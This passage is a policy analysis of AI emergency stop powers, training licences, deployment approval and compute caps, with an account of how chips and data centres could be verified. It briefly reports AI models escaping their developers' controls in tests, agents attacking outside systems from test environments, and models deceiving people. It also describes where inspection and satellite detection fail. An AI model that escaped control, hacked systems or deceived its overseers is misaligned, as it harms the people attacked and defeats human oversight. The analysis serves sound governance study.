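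Anthropic's draft covers the risk of a model evading its developer's controls. It also appears to cover internal use, since it bars other agencies from suspending such use. To stop the model, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that nine simulated attempts in 200 show an imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. That would be difficult, and the model would keep running until the judge ruled.

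The other measures would do little. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't cover the simulated escapes and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The European Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't on the market, and the AI Act largely exempts research and development before release. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could demand the model and test it, but the bill's ban applies only to deployment, so the company could keep using the model in-house. The June executive order applies only if the company volunteers.

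The case therefore depends on the words "internal use" in section 8. In early December it was unclear whether Trahan's rewrite would keep them.

### Evidence, imminence, staff and reach

The Secretary needs timely evidence to stop a model. In the example, the evaluators supplied it, but only very large developers have to retain a licensed evaluator. The Secretary can also suspend a smaller company's model, but might learn of the danger only after an incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their own models, including from internal use. That requirement helps only if the company recognises the risk and admits it.

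Officials also need to know what "imminent" means. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given month. Over a year the chance is about 11%, which almost anyone would find intolerable, but no particular day looks like an emergency. The FRONTIER Act defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, this model would probably qualify from the first day, and the word "imminent" would add almost nothing to the requirement.

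A court might read the word more strictly, because the section is about emergencies. In 1996 the Supreme Court read similar words in a federal waste law to require a threat that exists now, even if the injury comes later. That would be a sensible standard for AI too, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by writing it into the bill.

Someone in government has to understand the evidence. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, which the assessment must then use. A department short of experts therefore has a reason not to publish any. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Energy Department to do a large amount of testing without new funding.

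The order also has to cover every copy of the model. An outsider can see when a public chatbot goes offline, but not whether a company has stopped using a model on its own servers. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for inspections and remote data to verify a shutdown. Section 8 has no such procedure, though a licensed evaluator with continuous access could check at the largest companies.

Neither bill lets officials stop everyone from using a model whose weights have been published. A section 8 order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the stopped model's output. But people with no connection to the developer can keep running weights they have already downloaded. Officials therefore have to act before such models are released, which is the best argument for deployment approval.

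### Due process, politics and delay

Developers object that the FRONTIER Act lets the government take a product offline before hearing from the company. For a company earning $20 billion a year from a model, 45 days offline would cost about $2.5 billion in sales. Supporters usually reply that emergency powers are useless if the hearing comes first, and that the bill limits the damage with deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the Secretary.

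No court can review a provisional order until a final order follows, which weakens that reply. If the Secretary stops a model for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, the developer may never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but a single order issued just before a product launch could ruin the launch.

A separate agency could review emergency orders to stop a model, as happens in US aviation. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask a separate agency to review the claim of urgency, and that agency must decide within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same two deadlines, but the company has to petition the department that issued the order, and the petition fails if the department doesn't answer in time.

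A 2026 court case supports the fear of political misuse. Earlier that year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unconstitutional retaliation. According to Faegre Drinker, she wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She put the ruling on hold for seven days to allow an appeal, and a related case was still pending in Washington.

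The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this by requiring the Secretary to give reasons, send every order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones. But its exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the section itself or to the Secretary's authority. Read literally, it leaves out a company that accepts the law but says a particular provisional order was revenge. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear the case anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the Act.

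Requiring a judge to rule before a model is stopped, as Anthropic's draft does, gives better protection against a vindictive official, but it takes longer. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when a lawyer shows that harm is imminent, but a dispute over what a model might do next is harder to settle overnight than one over a leaking chemical plant. A compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a few days and require a judge's consent for anything longer. Officials could then act immediately in a crisis, and a company stopped out of spite would be back online within the week.

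Delay is a more serious objection to deployment approval, which holds up every model to catch the few dangerous ones. If a model that finds software flaws is held up for a month, defenders can't use it during that month. Trump postponed signing his own voluntary scheme because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Stopping a model after release also disrupts customers who have built on it. The Congressional Research Service found that Anthropic's withdrawal in June had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI.

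## Licences to train

A training licence is government permission that a developer must get before starting a large training run, and an official can refuse it. Emergency orders and deployment approval, by contrast, deal with models that already exist. By December 2026, no US law required a training licence, and apparently no other country's law did either.

### Permission for what?

Several other requirements resemble a training licence. They differ in who applies and in what the applicant can't do without permission.

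| Requirement | Who applies | What is forbidden without it | Can an official refuse? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Developer | Operating without a current filing | No | Disclosure statement in the FRONTIER Act |
| Auditor's licence | Outside assessor | Making adequacy assessments | Yes | IVOs in the FRONTIER Act |
| Company licence | Developer, for all its work | Doing business in advanced AI | Yes | Representative Jayapal's federal charters |
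| Training licence | Developer, for one run | Starting the run | Yes | ControlAI's proposal |
| Deployment approval | Developer, for one finished model | Releasing the model | Yes | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

A training licence is most easily confused with a company licence, which works like a bank charter. A chartered bank doesn't ask the government before making each loan, and a licensed AI company could likewise start any training run it wanted unless its licence said otherwise.

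### From application to revocation

No government has licensed training runs, but proposals and licensing practice in other industries suggest how a government would do it. Suppose a developer whose last model took 10^26 operations to train wants to train one with 10^27. Its cluster performs 10^20 operations a second, so the run will take about 116 days.

An application for a training licence would state the amount of compute, where the chips are, which data and methods the developer will use, who can access the weights, and which results would make the developer stop training. As evidence, the developer could submit tests of its last model, tests of small versions of the new one, and an outside review of its security. The authority would need a deadline for its decision and a rule for what happens if it misses it.

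A licence would probably come with conditions. The authority might require the run to pause for tests when it reaches 3 × 10^26 operations, on about day 35. It might also keep the model off the internet and restrict its use inside the company. Inspectors would have to confirm that the run stayed within its limits, using the same measurements of computing that a compute cap requires.

If the authority revoked the licence on day 60, the run would stop, but a half-trained model would remain on the developer's servers. The law would therefore have to specify whether the developer must lock the weights away or delete them.

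A licensing regime would also have to define a training run, because a developer that decides late to add reinforcement learning could need a licence for a model that is already mostly trained.

### The proposals of 2023

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI instead. Later that month Microsoft proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them.

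In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework set no compute threshold and didn't make clear whether a company needed permission for each training run. The senators' 2025 bill would require testing and leave licensing to a later proposal from the Energy Department.

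Opponents argued that licences would protect the leading companies from competition. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote in July 2023 that strict controls on building models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them. Industry support also faded. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

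### A licence at every stage

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* contains the most explicit proposal for a training licence. An independent US regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence for any model above 10^25 operations. The applicant would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous.
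- A compute licence for cloud companies and data centres above 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. They would declare its purposes and sectors, and approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant capability.

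The compute licence has a low threshold of 10^17 operations a second, which about 100 leading chips of 2023 can perform. At full speed, those chips would need more than three years to train a model that required a training licence. The low threshold makes it harder to hide a large run by spreading it over many small sites, but the licence would also apply to universities and ordinary hosting companies that will never train a frontier model.

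Some bans would apply to models of any size. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. They also could not build a system without a safety case, a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. The US version, read literally, requires the opposite, presumably because of a drafting error. The ban on AI that improves AI could apply to developers who use a model to write code for its successor, which is much more common than letting a model design one unaided.

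An international version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* adds penalties for developers that break the bans. A regulator could revoke their licences, delete their systems and pursue criminal charges against them.

### Permission in steps

In *AI Regulation*, the researcher Shahar Avin drew a flow chart that starts before training and ends years after release. In the chart, a developer on a sanctions list can't rent the computing power. For everyone else, the next step depends on the capabilities they expect the model to have. Training a very-high-risk model is a serious crime, while training a high-risk model requires permission from a national regulator or a recognised peer-review process.

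The developer gets permission in stages. It first trains a "minimal viable model", sends it to outside evaluators and registers it with the regulator. If the model behaves in unexpectedly risky ways, the developer stops, warns other developers and pays for research into the cause. Otherwise, it trains a series of larger models, with outside tests along the way. Further checks follow when the developer trains the model for particular tasks and before deployment.

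Avin lists prerequisites for the plan that nobody had started on, including agreed risk thresholds, a law against unlicensed training, and investigators able to detect it. He also excludes national security uses, and models that begin without warning to deceive their developers between two steps. His chart draws on work from 2023, and there are still no agreed risk thresholds.

### A veto at the end

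In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616, which lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended. The bill would not have required developers to get permission to train, though people sometimes describe it as a licensing bill.

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking. While building such a model, a developer would have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity. Before deploying it, the developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new Commerce Department office and submit the results. The office would have compared the harm a person could do with the model to the harm they could do without it.

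If the office accepted the developer's notice on 1 March, it would have had until the end of May to complete a review. It could then have prohibited deployment if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that had not been sufficiently mitigated. The developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried a prison sentence of up to ten years.

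This was a somewhat weak veto. The office could choose not to review a model, and the text didn't expressly require developers to wait for a result, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. "Deploy" meant giving access to someone outside the company, so in-house use never triggered a review. The office also couldn't require tests for any other danger, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

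### A pause, then a charter

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its four main restrictions apply to different things.

| Restriction | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Always |
| Pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | From the start, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
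| Federal charter | Every company that builds or sells such systems | After the pause |
| Approval | Each such system before public deployment | After the pause |

Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the charter as a requirement on companies, which makes it a company licence. Another clause might create a training licence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the department's rules would make companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. If officials could reject those plans, developers would in effect need a licence to train. Otherwise, a chartered company could start any run that didn't aim at superintelligence.

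The length of the pause depends on hiring. Under most laws, a president who dislikes a regulator can weaken it by leaving its posts empty. Here, doing so would prolong the pause and harm the industry more than filling the posts would, unless officials found a way to classify an understaffed department as "fully staffed".

The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence, and that definition changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints their statement. This definition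 is narrower, but it doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert. A model could beat the average adult at most written tasks long before it could beat the experts.

Accounts also differ on how the bill treats the warning signs of superintelligence. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that show "precursor characteristics", such as an ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a sign to watch for. A strict ban on deception could cover much of what companies sell today, because models already deceive people in some tests.

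Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress, but they would still need Republican votes.

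### China checks at launch

China comes closest to licensing AI models, but its rules apply to services offered to the public. When Avin drew his chart, newspapers were reporting that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, was considering licences for generative AI. The regulator's interim measures took effect in August 2023 and require a security assessment and a filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

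In the "filing" process, officials test the model and can hold it back, so it works more like deployment approval than registration. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard published that year, companies were to check at least 1,000 sample answers, largely for political and social content, and 90% of the answers had to be acceptable.

The rules do cover training. Developers must use lawful data, and the standard requires them to inspect at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, of which 96% must pass. However, officials look at this evidence when the company wants to launch, after the model has been trained. The measures expressly exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company could train a very large model and use it only in-house without filing under them.

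The EU requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which the provider may know before training starts. The provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to go ahead.

### Why control training at all?

Licensing training makes sense only if serious harm can arise before release, later controls would come too late, and officials can judge the risk in advance.

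The events of 2026 support the claim that models can do harm before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. MeriTalk also describes Claude models that got into the systems of three organisations from test environments, and a Meta model that hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. But all of these models could already act on computers. During pretraining, a model mostly predicts text and has no way to act, and the main danger is that someone steals the weights. The danger grows when reinforcement learning gives the model tools and tasks, so these incidents are a stronger reason to control that stage and internal use than to control the start of pretraining.

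Later controls may come too late for some harms but not others. Nobody can recall published or stolen weights, and an escaped model might copy itself before anyone noticed, but a company can withdraw a hosted chatbot within hours. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also covers development, so the Secretary of Commerce could stop a training run partway through if a test gave a clear warning. Licensing adds most where the warning comes too late or never reaches an official. It also lets officials decide before the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, when it is much easier to refuse.

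The claim that officials can judge the risk in advance is the weakest.

### A run nobody can forecast

Developers can predict some results of training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final training error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It had also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but said that some abilities remained hard to foresee.

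The developer applying to train a model with 10^27 operations plans to use ten times the computing of its last model. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the extra computing alone would improve the model by a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The developer also wants to try a new training method, which might add nothing or as much as two years of ordinary progress. If it adds two years, the total gain would be nearly the whole distance. Even with an exact figure, the authority wouldn't know whether the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because general scores don't measure that.

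An authority that required a reliable forecast before granting a licence would effectively ban new methods, because it would have to refuse this run and every other run that used one.

Drug regulation offers a better model for training licences than forecasting does. A US company that wants to try a new drug on people sends its laboratory and animal data to the Food and Drug Administration, and can begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency puts it on hold. The agency can allow a trial before anyone knows whether the drug is safe because the trial starts with small doses and few people, which limits the harm from an error.

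Avin's steps apply the same idea to training. If the authority required tests after every threefold increase in computing, Ho and colleagues' formula implies that extra computing alone would raise capability between tests by less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This estimate is rough because the formula describes finished models, and a model tested before reinforcement learning may show little of what it will later do. The new method could also produce a sudden jump. Still, the authority would have to judge only the next step, using fresh evidence from the last one.

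Nuclear licensing shows where the approach could fail. Under the older of two US procedures, a company gets a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to run it. Regulators can therefore leave some safety questions open during construction, when the reactor has no fuel and can't melt down. But a model with tools can do damage while the developer is still training it, so its containment has to work before training reaches that stage.

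### What would justify a refusal?

The authority therefore has to judge mainly whether the developer could contain a model that turned out worse than expected. It could reasonably refuse a licence if:

- security testers managed to copy the weights of the developer's last model
- the last model escaped its controls and the developer still doesn't know why
- a smaller model trained with the same method showed a dangerous ability that the planned safeguards failed to contain
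- the application names no result that would make the developer stop

All of these are facts about the developer or existing models. They would let the authority refuse one company and license a more careful rival. A general fear that the next generation of models will be too dangerous applies equally to both companies. Officials who hold that view are proposing a pause, and Congress should decide on it openly.

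The difficult case is a developer that has excellent security but can't show what its model will do. Under ControlAI's rule, it would not get a licence because it has no safety case. The drug agency can similarly put a trial on hold if the company's data are insufficient to assess the risk. With tests at each step, the authority could ask for a safety case that covers only the next threefold increase. That is still demanding, but a developer might be able to meet it.

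### Large firms and small ones

A licence could protect the leading companies from competition. If applying for one costs $1 million, that adds about 1.4% to the cost of a run at the usual American threshold of 10^26 operations, using Heim and Koessler's chip price of $70 million. It adds 14% at ControlAI's threshold of 10^25, so the objection is stronger there. ControlAI's application licence could harm competition more, because it would also cover small companies that only build products on someone else's model.

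Avin proposes to remedy concentration with a scheme borrowed from drug patents. A developer would have exclusive control of its model for some years. Then, after an outside audit, the model would become open source or, if it was still dangerous, pass to a national body or an international consortium. An American developer would probably demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

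### Capture and political pressure

Regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate. ControlAI suggests funding its proposed regulator through fees, which supply nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget. The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, but if only five developers paid for an AI regulator, each would supply about a fifth of the fees and would have some leverage when complaining about a slow decision. Congress could reduce this pressure by fixing the fees in law and making up any shortfall.

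A president could also use the licences to reward and punish. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column on the Sanders-Casar bill, warns of politicisation because a cabinet department would decide which advanced systems may proceed. The column's comparison with the finances of the Postal Service and Amtrak is much weaker, and its author concedes that their losses don't prove an AI regulator would fail. But Judge Lin's recent ruling that the Pentagon unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic supports the worry about politicisation. An official who has to approve every large training run would have many more chances to retaliate than one who can act only in an emergency.

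ControlAI would instead give the decision to commissioners with staggered terms, roughly balanced between the parties. This only works if the president can't dismiss them at will, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials.

### The US Constitution

Congress can regulate AI companies under its power over interstate commerce. The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle, because courts are deeply suspicious of any law that requires permission to speak. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights or the act of training them.

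If training counted as speech, a licence would have to meet the rules that the Supreme Court set for film censors in 1965, which include a quick decision, prompt review by a court, and a burden of proof on the censor. Most training licences would put that burden on the developer. The government would answer that it is regulating a dangerous activity, regardless of what the finished model produces. A compute threshold supports that argument because it doesn't depend on content. ControlAI's application licence is more open to this challenge because developers would have to declare what their product is for.

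Criminal penalties raise a separate problem because courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. A developer facing 20 years in prison would ask which humans its model must not exceed, and in how many domains. A ban on training above 10^25 operations without permission is much easier to defend against that challenge.

Congress would also have to create the licence explicitly. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, so the Commerce Department couldn't safely base a licensing system on an old statute.

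### Who would read the applications?

S. 5616 would have let the new office hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules on pay and dismissal. Eight agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, and its staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The bill would have authorised $50 million.

That might have been enough for an office that reviewed finished models when it chose to. A training authority would have to examine every application, return at each test, and deal with failed runs that never become products. ControlAI's lower threshold would roughly double the work, judging by the forecast of how many models will cross each threshold by the end of 2028.

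The authority would need fewer AI specialists if it concentrated on containment. Government security agencies already know how to test whether an outsider can steal a protected file or whether a network is cut off from the internet. Judging a new training method requires AI specialists, whom developers are also trying to hire. An authority with only a few of them could reserve them for training runs that use new methods.

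## Compute caps and how they would be checked

Under a compute cap, officials can't approve a training run above the limit, as they could under a licensing system. As of early December 2026, no country appeared to have a cap in law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest among US bills, because its pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would act as a cap until the proposed federal department was ready. The detailed proposals come from researchers and campaigners, who mostly want an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

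### Operations, speed and hardware

A cap on total training compute limits the number of operations in a run, however long the run takes. Officials need a record of the whole run to check it. A cap on computing rate limits operations per second. An inspector can check this cap by counting the chips and multiplying by their rated speed, without knowing what the chips are computing.

Under a rate cap alone, a developer could still use more total compute by training for longer. A cluster running at 10^19 operations a second would pass 10^26 operations in 116 days and 10^27 in a little over three years.

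A rate cap can also apply to running a finished model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives 10^20 operations a second as an example ceiling. At that speed, the 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could produce some 170 million tokens a second, enough for more than a million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. Unlike a cap on training, the ceiling would limit how many copies of an AI one cluster could run at once.

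Limits on hardware restrict what people can make, own or build. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes quotas on chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep computing power outside a monitored facility if it exceeds that of 16 H100s. (The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Hardware limits are blunt because the same chips can train new models or run existing ones.

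### How high the ceiling would be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a ceiling.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval, licence or registration from | Limits on speed or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 | Monitoring of any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents |
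| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, but see below | None given | Chip production quotas, with no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^19 operations a second; licence from 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 operations a second for running a model; licence from 10^18 |

It is uncertain whether Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the cap at 10^25. They want to halt training above some threshold, but they mention 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny. Raymond Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he may know that the team meant a ban. The Miotti figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten's account of *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Miotti heads ControlAI, and the lower thresholds match those at which ControlAI would require licences.

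Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025) that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. A ceiling of 10^27 would allow a training run about twice the size of Grok 4's. A ceiling of 10^24 would prohibit repeating the training of GPT-4, which took about 20 times that amount, or of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model that Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24.

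They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the ceiling too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Existing models could stay in use. A ceiling of 10^27 is based instead on the assumption that models somewhat larger than those of 2025 are still safe enough to build.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel adjust the compute ceiling whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute, so that the ceiling keeps up with better training methods.

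### How fast chips reach a ceiling

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose each one delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Then:

time in seconds = ceiling ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

| Chips | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
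| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Lower compute caps are harder to enforce because it takes fewer chips to exceed them. Exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 80,000 chips, and few organisations have that many in one place. A hundred chips can exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

The 16-chip rule works well for a ceiling of 10^24 operations, since an unmonitored owner of 16 chips would need five years to exceed it. The rule works less well for the separate ceiling on existing models, because the same chips could complete 10^23 operations of further training in six months. They could pass the 10^22 line, where approval begins, in 18 days.

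### Checking a data centre that officials know about

Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 and a company declares a data centre with 20,000 of these chips. Together they could exceed the ceiling in about two weeks, so an inspector who came once a month might miss an entire forbidden run. Officials would therefore need several kinds of check. The readiness ratings below come from Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware-based mechanisms in April 2026. "Near-term" means a check needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

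| Check | What it tells officials | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Who owns which chips | Near-term | Many chips were sold before any registry existed |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | Doesn't show what the chip is doing |
| Cloud customer check | Who rents computing, and how much | Near-term | Providers don't pool their records, and companies with their own chips have no provider |
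| Inspection | Whether the site matches its declaration | Usable now | Takes many staff and can't be continuous everywhere |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates; otherwise near-term | Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who don't cooperate |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

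TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few suppliers, a registry could give each chip an identity at the factory and track it to the data centre and eventually to the scrapyard. The company's 20,000 declared chips would have to match the manufacturers' records.

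To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. According to one estimate that Ansari cites, a worldwide system with a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

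If the company rents out its chips, it already knows who pays and how many chip-hours each customer uses. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours at the speed assumed here. The company could alert officials when a customer reached half that number, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Inspectors can then confirm that the declared chips are there and look for undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors permanent physical access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear plant since 1978 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because every chip in a facility depends on the same power supply.

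Software can often distinguish training from other work by its pattern of power use, network traffic and memory use. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model. But if a site runs 10,000 jobs and only ten break the rules, a 5% error rate on the rest would produce about 500 false alarms. Ansari also warns that training and running a model may become harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning already combines the two.

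Inspectors could settle some doubtful cases by rerunning a few stretches of training. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, and inspectors would compare their results with those copies. Researchers have proposed such "proof-of-training" methods but haven't yet made one that is both efficient and provably secure.

A tamper-resistant counter on each chip would measure computation more directly, and could stop the chip when it reached a licensed amount. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the system would be in general use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering need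 not be impossible but must leave evidence that they can find later.

A government could largely enforce a domestic cap through inspections, cloud records and subpoenas. States that don't trust each other need stronger proof of compliance, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

These checks work only on chips that officials know about. Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count, think officials could trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million untraced. A million H100s in one place would pass 10^27 operations in a month, but they would draw about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and would be very hard to conceal.

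The main difficulty is finding smaller sites. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs heavy cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one study, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Satellites would therefore probably detect a cluster able to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 within a year, but probably not one with 1,000 chips, which could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if its owner tried to hide it. But their detection limit rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, especially with informants. Developers have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across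 several continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier.

### Export controls and the chip bills

US export controls restrict which chips may go to which buyers, but they don't limit what a buyer trains with them. For example, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues, citing licensing records released in November. If a single buyer had received them all and they matched the chips in the table, that buyer could have passed 10^27 operations in about 33 days without breaking any compute limit. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China.

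The controls now also cover some rented computing. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries including China. Again, the requirement depends on the customer's nationality rather than the size of the training run.

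Congress may soon go further in restricting chip sales. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would make the ban permanent for the most advanced chips. The Match Act would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Neither bill would restrict an American company's training runs.

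The Chip Security Act would provide part of what a cap needs by requiring advanced chips sent abroad to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted them to a country such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement and let it accept software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can. The objection is sound, because a scheduled visit shows only what a site looks like on that day.

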